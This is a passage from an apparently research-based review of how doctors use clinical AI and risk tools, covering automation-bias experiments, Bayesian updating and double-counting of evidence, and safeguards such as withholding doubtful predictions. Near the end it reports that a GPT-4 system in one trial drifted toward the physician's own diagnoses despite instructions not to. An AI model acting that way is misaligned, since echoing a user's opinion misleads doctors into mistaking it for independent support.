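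In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, after showing them a category that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

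These studies are small or artificial, and they rarely measure patient outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI and clinical reasoning. It concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and that this evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### Agreeing with an error and being misled by it

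A doctor whose diagnosis matches a tool's wrong output may have been misled by it, or may have made the same mistake independently. Many experiments can't distinguish these cases because they record only the doctor's final answer.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 lung cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 91.7% with the AI and 83.2% without it. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, or about 15 distinct cases if all eight pathologists saw the same predictions.

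In 93 of these 120 readings, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. This looks like severe automation bias. But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 readings were right without the AI and wrong with it. The results can be expressed in several ways:

| What is counted | Readings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction | 93 of 120 | 78% |
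| Right alone but wrong with the AI, among all readings with a wrong prediction | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| The same 12, among readings where the pathologist was right alone | 12 of at most 39 | At least 31% |
| The same 12, among all assisted readings | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |

The 0.2% rate matters to a hospital deciding whether the AI does more harm than good. It is low mainly because this AI was seldom wrong. The pathologists also corrected 477 of their own mistakes with its help. The rate of at least 31% is the best guide to how often a wrong prediction leads a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis. The exact rate can't be calculated because Guo and colleagues do not report how many of the other 27 readings were right without the AI.

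For a law that relies on the physician to catch the AI's errors, the rate of 78% matters most. The patient gets the wrong diagnosis whether the pathologist was misled or would have made the same mistake anyway. Pathologists arrived at the correct diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 readings. Their review was therefore a weak safeguard against this AI's errors, even though the AI seldom caused theirs. A likely reason is that the slides that confuse the software also confuse people. (Pathologists also gave the wrong diagnosis in more than 300 readings where the AI was right, which suggests that under-reliance cost more correct diagnoses than being misled.)

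Even the 12 changed readings are an imperfect measure of harm. Some may be due to chance, since pathologists sometimes change their minds about a slide without any advice. The count may also miss some harm, because some of the 81 may have been mistakes that the pathologist would have corrected on a second look if the AI had not confirmed them. And because half of the pathologists read the cases with the AI first, a "change" is a difference between two readings and does not always mean that a pathologist abandoned an earlier diagnosis.

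### Counting the reversals

The clearest way to measure automation bias is to record the doctor's answer before and after showing the tool's output. Automation bias appears in cases where the doctor was right at first, the tool was wrong, and the doctor switched to a wrong answer.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 259 Swedish general practitioners, trainees and medical students. Participants looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums and chose between a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection, the diagnosis that may call for antibiotics. They then saw the photographs again with an invented AI's probabilities for each diagnosis. The AI was wrong about three of the 21.

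The AI improved participants' overall accuracy from 64% to 75%, but on the three photographs where it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Participants gave 322 correct answers about these three photographs before seeing the AI's output, then changed 174 of them (54%) to wrong answers. When the AI was right, they changed 284 of 3,132 correct answers (9%) to wrong ones. The 9% is a rough estimate of how often people abandon a correct answer for reasons other than the AI being wrong, although the paper's totals for the second round don't quite agree and the true figure may be lower.

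The gap between 54% and 9% still overstates the effect of the wrong advice. The three photographs were unusually hard, and a guess among three options would be right a third of the time. Some of the 322 correct answers were probably lucky guesses that people would have changed anyway. A better comparison would be a separate group that saw the same three photographs twice without advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted how often experts' estimates switched sides of a cut-off. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test that guides the choice of cancer drugs can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on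 the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert moved from the right side of the cut-off to the wrong side, in line with an incorrect AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. Judged by category, the AI's advice therefore did slightly more harm than good when it changed the expert's answer. Yet the experts' percentages were closer to the truth on average with the AI's help. This is possible because a small shift can push an estimate across a cut-off, while a large improvement may leave the category unchanged.

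The 7% is also a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate would be higher if it covered only cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review that found comparable rates of 6 to 11% in other medical fields, but these rates are hard to transfer between tools because they depend on how often each tool is wrong.

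Vinas and colleagues did not need a first answer from the doctors because the two groups of patients differed only in the label. Any consistent difference in how doctors treated the groups must have come from the label.

### Mistakes that doctors usually catch

Doctors did much better in an experiment with dangerous doses. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw the doses recommended by a supposed AI and said whether they would stop a machine from giving those doses automatically.

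Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in the blood pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the recommendation. When the nurse tried to change physicians' minds, only 5% of attempts worked.

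Festor and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 19 of the physicians, who looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe but did not check the chart or monitor more often. They seem to have recognised the dose as wrong from what they already knew about the patient and the drug. A doctor can't recognise a wrong "low risk" label this way, because the label looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

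The set-up also encouraged vigilance. The physicians were under no time pressure and had committed to a dose before seeing the AI's. They knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time, and the researchers asked them directly whether they would stop it. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have made physicians look better at catching errors than they would be with subtler ones. Even so, 17% of the unsafe recommendations, or about 13 of 76, would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague intervened.

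This and the experiments on labels and slides suggest that a physician's review is most useful against errors that conflict with something the physician can see or already knows. For example, a physician would be more likely to catch a recommendation to give an anticoagulant to a patient with a bleeding ulcer than a stroke score that overestimates everyone's risk by half.

### Experience, time pressure and training

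Experienced doctors resist wrong advice better than beginners, but they don't resist it completely. In the Swedish eardrum study, the average accuracy on the three photographs where the AI was wrong was as follows:

| Clinical experience | Before seeing the AI's answer | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

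Incorrect suggestions lowered the most experienced physicians' accuracy by 20 points, slightly more than the students', although Hedman and colleagues write that these physicians were not misled. The physicians still gave the most correct answers because they had started with the highest accuracy. Relative to their starting points, they lost about a third of their accuracy and the students lost about half.

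The pathology experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues also relied less on the AI the more years they had worked. The effect was modest. Each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, lowered reliance by 0.06 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). In the intensive care simulation, senior physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and junior physicians stopped 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion far more often, which may partly make up for their inexperience when a senior colleague is available.

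Experience probably helps only when the doctor has seen something like the error before. The physicians in the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues had worked for an average of 13 and 11 years, but none had treated the disease, which was invented.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The number of harmful reversals was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. Experts also gave the AI's estimate somewhat more weight during the countdown. With so few reversals, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in their number. A countdown also poorly reproduces the pressure of having many patients waiting.

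In the prescribing experiment, interruptions and complexity did not increase the effect of a missing alert. When the system failed to flag a dangerous prescription, the rate of missed errors rose by 33 percentage points in simple scenarios, 25 in simple scenarios with an interruption and 27 in complex ones. The students seem to have relied on the alerts even when they could have checked for themselves. If so, giving doctors more time would help only if they used it to check.

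In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice still influenced physicians who had received 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. General familiarity with the technology may be the wrong thing to teach. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But the more familiar clinicians were no better at telling good advice from bad, and they tended to make worse choices.

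Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with strong training in clinical research might do better with a label like theirs, because they would be more likely to test it against their patients' results. A doctor who did so would notice that she had left few of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had little basis for saying how many of them would have recovered without the drug. The experiments did not test whether research training helps.

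## How to combine the category with the physician's own findings

A doctor treating one patient usually can't tell whether the risk category is wrong, because finding that out takes many patients. Even when the tool is sound, the doctor must decide how much its result should change their own estimate. There is a correct way to calculate this, and two large experiments, one with Danish general practitioners and one with radiologists, measured how far doctors depart from it.

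### Updating on a yes-or-no result

Suppose a woman has symptoms of a urinary tract infection, and her doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that bacteria are the cause. A tool predicts, yes or no, whether a laboratory culture will detect bacteria. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 60%, so it predicts yes for 80 of every 100 women with an infection and, wrongly, for 40 of every 100 without one.

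The tool returns a yes for 80 of every 100 infected women and 40 of every 100 uninfected women. A yes is therefore twice as common among infected women, and this ratio, 80 / 40 = 2, is the likelihood ratio of a positive result. The tool returns a no for the other 20 infected and 60 uninfected women, so the likelihood ratio of a negative result is 20 / 60, or one third.

The doctor multiplies the odds of infection by the likelihood ratio:

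new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. A positive result doubles the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, or 67%. A negative result divides them by three, giving 1 to 3, or 25%. The negative result moves the estimate further because this tool misses few infections but raises many false alarms.

The same result leads to different conclusions in different patients:

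| Doctor's estimate before the result | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 80% | 89% | 57% |

If the doctor's treatment threshold is 50%, the tool affects the decision only for the second patient.

The calculation assumes that the doctor's first estimate is reasonable, that the tool is as accurate in patients like this one as in those its developer tested it on, and that the doctor's estimate and the tool's answer don't rest on the same facts. More precisely, the third assumption means that among women who have an infection, those with typical symptoms are no more likely to get a yes from the tool than those without them, and that the same is true among women who have no infection.

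### Counting the same evidence twice

The third assumption is the easiest for doctors to break. Suppose the doctor also dips a test strip in the woman's urine, and it is positive. If the strip is as accurate as the tool, and the tool did not use the strip's result, the odds double again, from 2:1 to 4:1, and the probability rises to 80%.

If the tool has already used the strip result, its positive answer partly reflects the positive strip, so the correct estimate stays at 67%. A doctor who raises it to 80% is treating two overlapping pieces of evidence as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect. This mistake can also lead to too little treatment. After a negative answer and a negative strip, the correct estimate is 25%, but a doctor who counts the strip twice arrives at 10%.

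This assumes that the tool extracts all the useful information from the strip and that its answer conveys all of it. A yes-or-no answer may not, because it hides whether the patient was just over the tool's cut-off or far above it, and the doctor might get a hint of that from the strip. The right answer could then differ somewhat from 67%, but the doctor still should not give the strip full weight.

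The doctor's first estimate can also overlap with the information the tool uses. If the doctor started at 50% partly because the woman has had three infections before, and the tool also used those infections from her record, multiplying the odds by two counts them twice. The doctor can avoid this by basing the first estimate only on information the tool lacks, such as today's symptoms. That is hard with a patient the doctor has known for years.

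### Starting from a probability

Some tools give a percentage instead of a yes or no. If a well-calibrated tool gives a woman a 40% probability of infection, that figure already accounts for how common infection is and for all the information the tool used. The doctor should therefore treat 40% as a starting point, not as a likelihood ratio, and adjust it only for findings the tool did not have.

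Suppose a tool that has used only a woman's medical records estimates her chance of infection at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The doctor then asks about her symptoms. Among women with similar complaints, these symptoms are four times as common in those who are infected as in those who are not. Multiplying the odds by four gives 8 to 3, or a 73% chance of infection.

From the symptoms alone, the doctor would have gone from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). The tool's 40% is twice the usual rate, so the woman's records are evidence for an infection, and the doctor's estimate should go up. To find out by how much, the doctor can divide the tool's odds by the usual odds (2/3 divided by 1/4 is about 2.7). Multiplying the doctor's own odds of 1 to 1 by 2.7 gives 73% again. A doctor who forms an opinion before seeing the tool's figure can easily mistake the 40% for a more doubtful second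 opinion and average the two estimates, which gives 45%.

Both routes assume that symptoms and records are separate evidence. If the doctor's estimate and the tool's are based on the same facts, as with most cardiovascular scores, the doctor should keep the one that has been checked against outcomes, which will usually be the tool's.

A doctor can use a risk category like a probability once they know what share of patients in that category have the event. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, an alert from the Epic sepsis model meant a 20% chance of sepsis, or odds of 1 to 4. If a nurse then notices a finding that the model does not use and that is three times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without, the probability rises to 43%. If the finding is three times as common in patients without sepsis, the probability falls to 8%.

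Researchers have sometimes counted events in people with both the risk category and the finding, as they did for calcium scans in people at borderline cardiovascular risk. The doctor then doesn't need a formula to combine the two, because the event rates already reflect any overlap between the risk score and the scan.

### The same accuracy under two names

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested whether doctors do this arithmetic differently when the evidence comes from an AI. In late 2025, they recruited 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of all Danish clinics. Each physician read descriptions of six women aged 22 to 35 with urinary symptoms. For each woman, the physician estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic, then saw a test result and answered again.

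The researchers randomly assigned 193 physicians to receive a dipstick result. The other 179 received a result from an invented AI tool that used the patient's medical history and dipstick result to predict the culture. Both groups were told that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, about what the white-cell strip achieves in Danish practice. Both groups should have changed their estimates equally because the figures were identical.

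Physicians under-relied on the AI. Those who saw an AI result changed their estimate by 11 percentage points on average, 41% less than the 18 points among those who saw a dipstick result. Much of the gap came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. In the AI group, 34% moved their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

The physicians who ignored the AI tended to work in clinics that used fewer video and email consultations and less microscopy. They did not differ measurably from those who used it in age, prescribing quality or familiarity with generative AI. When asked what had influenced them, the physicians who ignored it were more likely to mention distrust of the tool or not knowing how it reached its answer. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy, or that it had more data than they did. Nobody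 mentioned liability, perhaps because Danish patients almost never sue for malpractice.

Some caution was sensible, because the physicians had years of experience with dipsticks but knew the AI's accuracy only from what the researchers told them. A doctor who doubts a stated accuracy should respond less to the result. Huang and colleagues reply that the physicians responded more when the stated accuracy was higher, and that the gap was just as large among those who had thought dipsticks less accurate than the figures they were given. This shows that the physicians understood the figures, but they may still have believed them less when the source was an AI.

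General distrust also fails to explain which results the physicians discounted. For a physician who starts at 50%, the researchers' estimates imply the following averages:

| Result | Correct estimate | Dipstick group | AI group | AI group, leaving out those who ignored the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% | 71% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% | 30% |

Physicians took into account that a negative dipstick result is more informative than a positive one. But they shifted their estimates by about 15 points in either direction after an AI result, as if its positive and negative results were equally informative. Even physicians who used the tool gave its negative results too little weight.

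Huang and colleagues think the physicians were applying a rule taught in medical school, that a negative white-cell strip helps rule out infection. They had no such rule for the AI and did not work one out from its sensitivity and specificity. Physicians may instead have feared that relying on an unfamiliar tool would make them miss an infection. The researchers consider this less likely because it would not explain why positive and negative results had almost exactly the same effect, but they did not test it directly.

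The discounting affected treatment. When physicians had planned to prescribe, they dropped the antibiotic after a negative result in 40% of cases in the dipstick group and about 25% in the AI group. Overall, physicians prescribed in 14% of cases after a negative dipstick and about 18% after a negative AI result, though this difference could be due to chance. After positive results, the groups did not differ significantly. Distrust of the AI therefore led to more antibiotics, because physicians most distrusted its negative results, which weighed against treatment.

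### Doctors who were told about the overlap

In the second part of the experiment, each physician saw three more women with mild symptoms, this time with both an AI result and a dipstick result, which always agreed. The researchers told about half the physicians that the AI had not used the dipstick result. They told the rest that it had, and repeated this beneath each patient's dipstick result.

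Physicians changed their estimates by about 21 points whether or not they had been warned about the overlap. If they had calculated correctly from their own first estimates, the warned physicians would have changed theirs by 7 points less than the others. Excluding the physicians who had ignored the AI earlier did not change this result, and neither did excluding those who believed they could read a dipstick better than the AI could.

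Counting the dipstick twice also led to more prescriptions. The researchers compared cases with the same symptoms and equally accurate positive AI results. Physicians prescribed in 8% of cases when they saw only the AI result, and in about 16% when they also saw the positive dipstick that the AI had already used. This comparison covers only 130 decisions. Part of the increase could be justified, because a positive dipstick may add some information to a yes-or-no AI result. It is harder to justify the physicians' failure to respond less to the dipstick after the warning.

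More than three quarters of the physicians said it was important to see the dipstick result separately. This is reasonable because it lets them check the tool's input, but they could also end up counting the result twice.

The patients were fictitious, so the experiment can't show how many of the prescriptions were wrong. It also covers only doctors' first encounter with a tool. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that radiologists who get feedback on lung scans reject an AI less often over time, but do not stop.

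### Radiologists with an AI that outperformed most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with real X-rays and a real AI. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The AI had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

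The researchers varied the order of these conditions in three versions of the experiment. In two of them, radiologists read the same X-ray with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the prediction changed each radiologist's opinion. In one of these two, the readings were at least two weeks apart. Most patients had no definitive test, so the researchers judged answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had also seen the clinical history.

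On the two main findings, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their own estimates about 18% of the way towards them, but on average they got no closer to the experts' opinion. The clinical history did reduce the average error, by 4%, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. People who combine extra information correctly can't do worse on average, since they could always ignore it, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

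To describe how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model with two weights:

final odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^*b* × (radiologist's own odds)^*d*

The AI's likelihood ratio was the odds it gave divided by the usual odds of the finding, as in the urinary infection example. Someone who combines independent evidence correctly has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. An AI prediction that should have multiplied the odds by eight multiplied them by only about 1.7.

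In the model that fitted best, radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. The first error alone cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who underweights the prediction still adjusts in the right direction, though not far enough, and that is better than not adjusting at all.

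Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of eight:

| How much of the AI's evidence is new to the radiologist | Correct estimate | Estimate with the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 67% | 34% |
| None of it | 20% | 34% |

The radiologist responds in the same way in both cases, which is much too little in the first and too much in the second.

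Ignoring the overlap can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of X-rays, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts its probability at 50%. The AI gives 30%. If X-rays with such a shadow and an AI estimate of 30% usually turn out to be clear, the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap raises it instead, because 30% is higher than the 15% base rate. The researchers calculated that radiologists who ignored the overlap would update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In these assessments, the AI did make radiologists' estimates worse, by about 4 percentage points.

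### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a missed finding and a radiologist's fee of about $10 per patient. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly everything alone. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in about half of cases, in most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with leaving every case to a radiologist, the best division of cases led to fewer costly errors and saved about $5 per patient. This result is the main experimental support for separating the roles of doctor and software.

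The conclusion depends on the errors radiologists make in combining the evidence. Without those errors, the best policy would show them the prediction in many more cases. The calculation also treats one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would read cases the same way under the new arrangement. They might read differently if they know that the AI handles the easy cases, because they can infer that its predictions for the rest were uncertain.

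It is less clear that prescribers should work without seeing the tool's result. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when people ignore the overlap between the tool's information and their own. When the overlap is small, the tool helps even a doctor who counts some evidence twice. When it is moderate, a weak tool makes decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When it is large, showing the doctor the result is never worthwhile, and either the doctor or the tool should decide alone.

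A radiologist and an AI that look at the same image have mostly the same information. Huang and colleagues point out that a general practitioner who asks about symptoms shares much less information with a tool that searches ten years of records. Antibiotic prescribing is therefore a better candidate for joint decisions than reading X-rays, provided that the tool does not also use the result of the test the doctor has just done. No experiment has yet compared the two arrangements for prescriptions with real patients.

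### How a doctor can trust a tool too little and still be misled

These results seem to contradict the experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians kept following a meaningless label, while a third of the Danish physicians ignored a useful result. The difference arises partly because the studies used different tasks and told doctors different things about the tool, but one doctor can easily make both mistakes.

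A doctor might prescribe when the probability of infection is above 50% but give the tool's positive result only half the weight it deserves, multiplying the odds of infection by about 1.4 instead of 2.

| Doctor's own estimate | Correct estimate after a positive result | This doctor's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 62% | 54% | Prescribes |
| 38% | 55% | 46% | Does not prescribe |

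The doctor has followed a wrong result if the first patient turns out to have no infection, and has ignored a correct result if the second patient turns out to be infected. The doctor gave the result too little weight both times. The first decision was also correct on the evidence, because even a doctor who calculates perfectly will treat some people who don't need treatment.

Knowing whether doctors trust a tool too much or too little on average is therefore not very informative. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the more demanding test of whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

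Many clinicians judge poorly when they reject an algorithm's advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images by doctors who made a diagnosis, saw an AI's, and could then change their own. The AI's diagnosis differed from theirs 499 times. Doctors accepted it in 395 of these cases and were right in 96% of them, but they were right in only 32% of the 104 cases where they rejected it. Otology professors rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than trainees did, and they were also wrong in most of those cases. In 13 of the 499 disagreements, a doctor changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Rejecting the AI's diagnosis led to more errors than accepting it mainly because this AI was rarely wrong.

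*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar balance for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. A correct suggestion from the AI led the examiner to correct a wrong diagnosis in 8% of cases, but in 16% the examiner disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong.

An experiment with members of the public suggests that people give advice too much weight when it contradicts a firm belief. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. Those with a firm belief hardly changed their answers when the verdict confirmed it, but changed them a lot when the verdict contradicted it, and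 by more than participants who had been unsure to begin with.

Correct updating produces the opposite pattern. With a likelihood ratio of one third, someone at 50% should drop by 25 points, to 25%, while someone at 95% should drop by only 9, to 86%. Doctors may not behave like these participants, but the radiologists showed something similar. The AI's predictions made their judgments worse when they had been confident that a finding was absent. A doctor who updated like the participants would seem sceptical in most cases but defer when their own evidence was strongest.

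Physicians seem to benefit more from an AI when they know how good their own judgement is. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data on the 227 radiologists, using 15 findings instead of two. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, gained more from the AI. A typical difference in calibration was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, which is small but as large as the average gain. This association was no longer statistically significant with some other measures of calibration, and it does not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them better at using an AI.

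### Questions to ask about a category

Few doctors will multiply odds during a ten-minute appointment, but they can ask four questions about a label before they use it.

Before adding a finding, the doctor most needs to know whether the tool has already used it. If nobody can tell them, they can calculate the estimate both ways. For the woman with a positive result and a positive strip, the estimate is 67% if the tool used the strip and 80% if it did not. A doctor who would prescribe at 60% can go ahead in either case, but one who would prescribe only at 75% needs to find out whether the tool used the strip, or wait for the culture.

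A tool may be less accurate for a doctor's patients than for those it was tested on. Sensitivity can be lower in patients with mild or early disease, who are often the ones the doctor is unsure about. If infection is half as common in the doctor's practice as it was where the tool was calibrated, a risk estimate of 40% will probably be too high, even if the tool still ranks patients correctly.

To interpret the category, a physician needs to know how many patients with the label have the event, and how many without it do. "High risk" might mean 10% over ten years or 20% over the next few hours. If the rate among patients without the label is 1.2%, as in the example of the tool that flagged 1,825 of 10,000 patients, the lack of a flag is reassuring for most of them, but it is not if the rate is 8%.

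The doctor should count only findings that the tool did not use, and be careful with those that often occur together. Fatigue and loss of appetite, for example, may be two signs of one illness, and treating them as separate evidence is the same mistake as counting one dipstick result twice.

Doctors rarely know the likelihood ratio of a finding, but they can work out what it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a sepsis alert means a 20% risk, and antibiotics are worth giving above 10%. To withhold them, the doctor has to bring the odds down from 1 to 4 to below 1 to 9. That takes a finding with a likelihood ratio below 0.44, which means it is less than half as common in patients with sepsis as in other patients who set off the alert. A normal temperature would not count if the model already uses temperature. Sitting up and eating lunch might count, if the doctor has good reason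 to think that patients with early sepsis seldom do so.

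## Which safeguards make a physician's review effective

Busy doctors won't work through these questions for every patient, so developers and hospitals also try to improve the review by changing what the doctor sees, when they see it, and who checks the decision afterwards. A safeguard works if doctors correct more of the tool's wrong outputs without rejecting more of its right ones. Researchers have tested several safeguards, mostly with written cases, but have much less evidence on how well the usual checks on medicines work when the advice comes from software.

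### Withholding doubtful outputs

In selective prediction, the tool withholds its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong and displays a notice that it has done so. This prevents the withheld predictions from misleading the doctor. Developers have mostly estimated the benefit in simulations, which assume that a doctor who gets no prediction decides exactly as they would have without the tool.

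In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians, about three quarters of them physicians. Each clinician read nine cases of patients who were struggling to breathe and decided, for each patient, whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

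Clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI's prediction for every condition. The remaining 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. For the conditions with a prediction that the researchers had marked for hiding, the results were:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
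|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment missed, among patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment given, among patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented the unnecessary treatment they had caused. But clinicians still missed needed treatments about as often as those who saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had ticked a box saying they understood it did not mean that. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. For example, a clinician who sees "pneumonia: likely" can easily prescribe an antibiotic and forget about heart failure.

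The order of the cases may explain part of the increase in missed treatments. The clinicians all worked without AI first, and the increase was about the same in both groups, so it could reflect tiredness or haste. The comparison between the two AI groups does not have this weakness, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

Withholding a wrong prediction still seems better than showing it. If 100 patients needed a treatment and 100 did not, withholding would spare 14 patients an unnecessary treatment. About one more patient would miss a needed treatment, but that difference could easily be due to chance. However, the researchers chose which predictions to hide by looking up the patients' true diagnoses. A real tool has to rely on something like its own confidence, so it will show some wrong predictions and hide more of the right ones.

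Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the side effect. Among clinicians who had used such a tool before, the share of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher when predictions were withheld than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the clinicians with this experience were also older and more often physicians.

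### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

A hospital can require doctors to write down their own assessment before the software shows its output. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. Seventy American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, with help from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's.

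In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. Another 43 answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and then pasted their answers into the system. It listed where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis, and let them revise. Physicians scored 75% on their own, 82% after revising and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The AI alone scored 87%.

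The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Among those who answered first, revising improved this part of the score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

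These results seem to be weak evidence against recording a judgement first, because the AI was more accurate than the physicians and any arrangement that moved them closer to its answers was likely to raise their scores. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial can't show which order protects patients better when the advice is wrong.

The trial also showed that the AI's answers shifted towards the doctor's, which the researchers had told it to disregard. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had received them, compared with 3% where it had not. A doctor who sees such a list may mistake a repetition of their own opinion for independent support. Software can avoid this by producing its analysis before it receives the doctor's. A fixed equation such as PREVENT doesn't have this problem because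 the doctor's opinion isn't an input.

Recording the doctor's judgement before showing the AI's keeps the AI from shaping the doctor's first impression, but it does not stop the doctor from abandoning a correct answer. Participants in the Swedish eardrum study all answered first, and wrong advice still changed many of their correct answers. It also does not help when the doctor and the tool make the same mistake.

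The hospital benefits most clearly, because it can compare the doctor's first answer, the tool's output and the final decision, and count how often doctors change right answers to wrong ones. But physicians who answered first in the trial by Everett and colleagues took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. An extra minute for each of 60 risk categories adds up to an hour, and a doctor in a hurry can enter any answer to get to the next screen.

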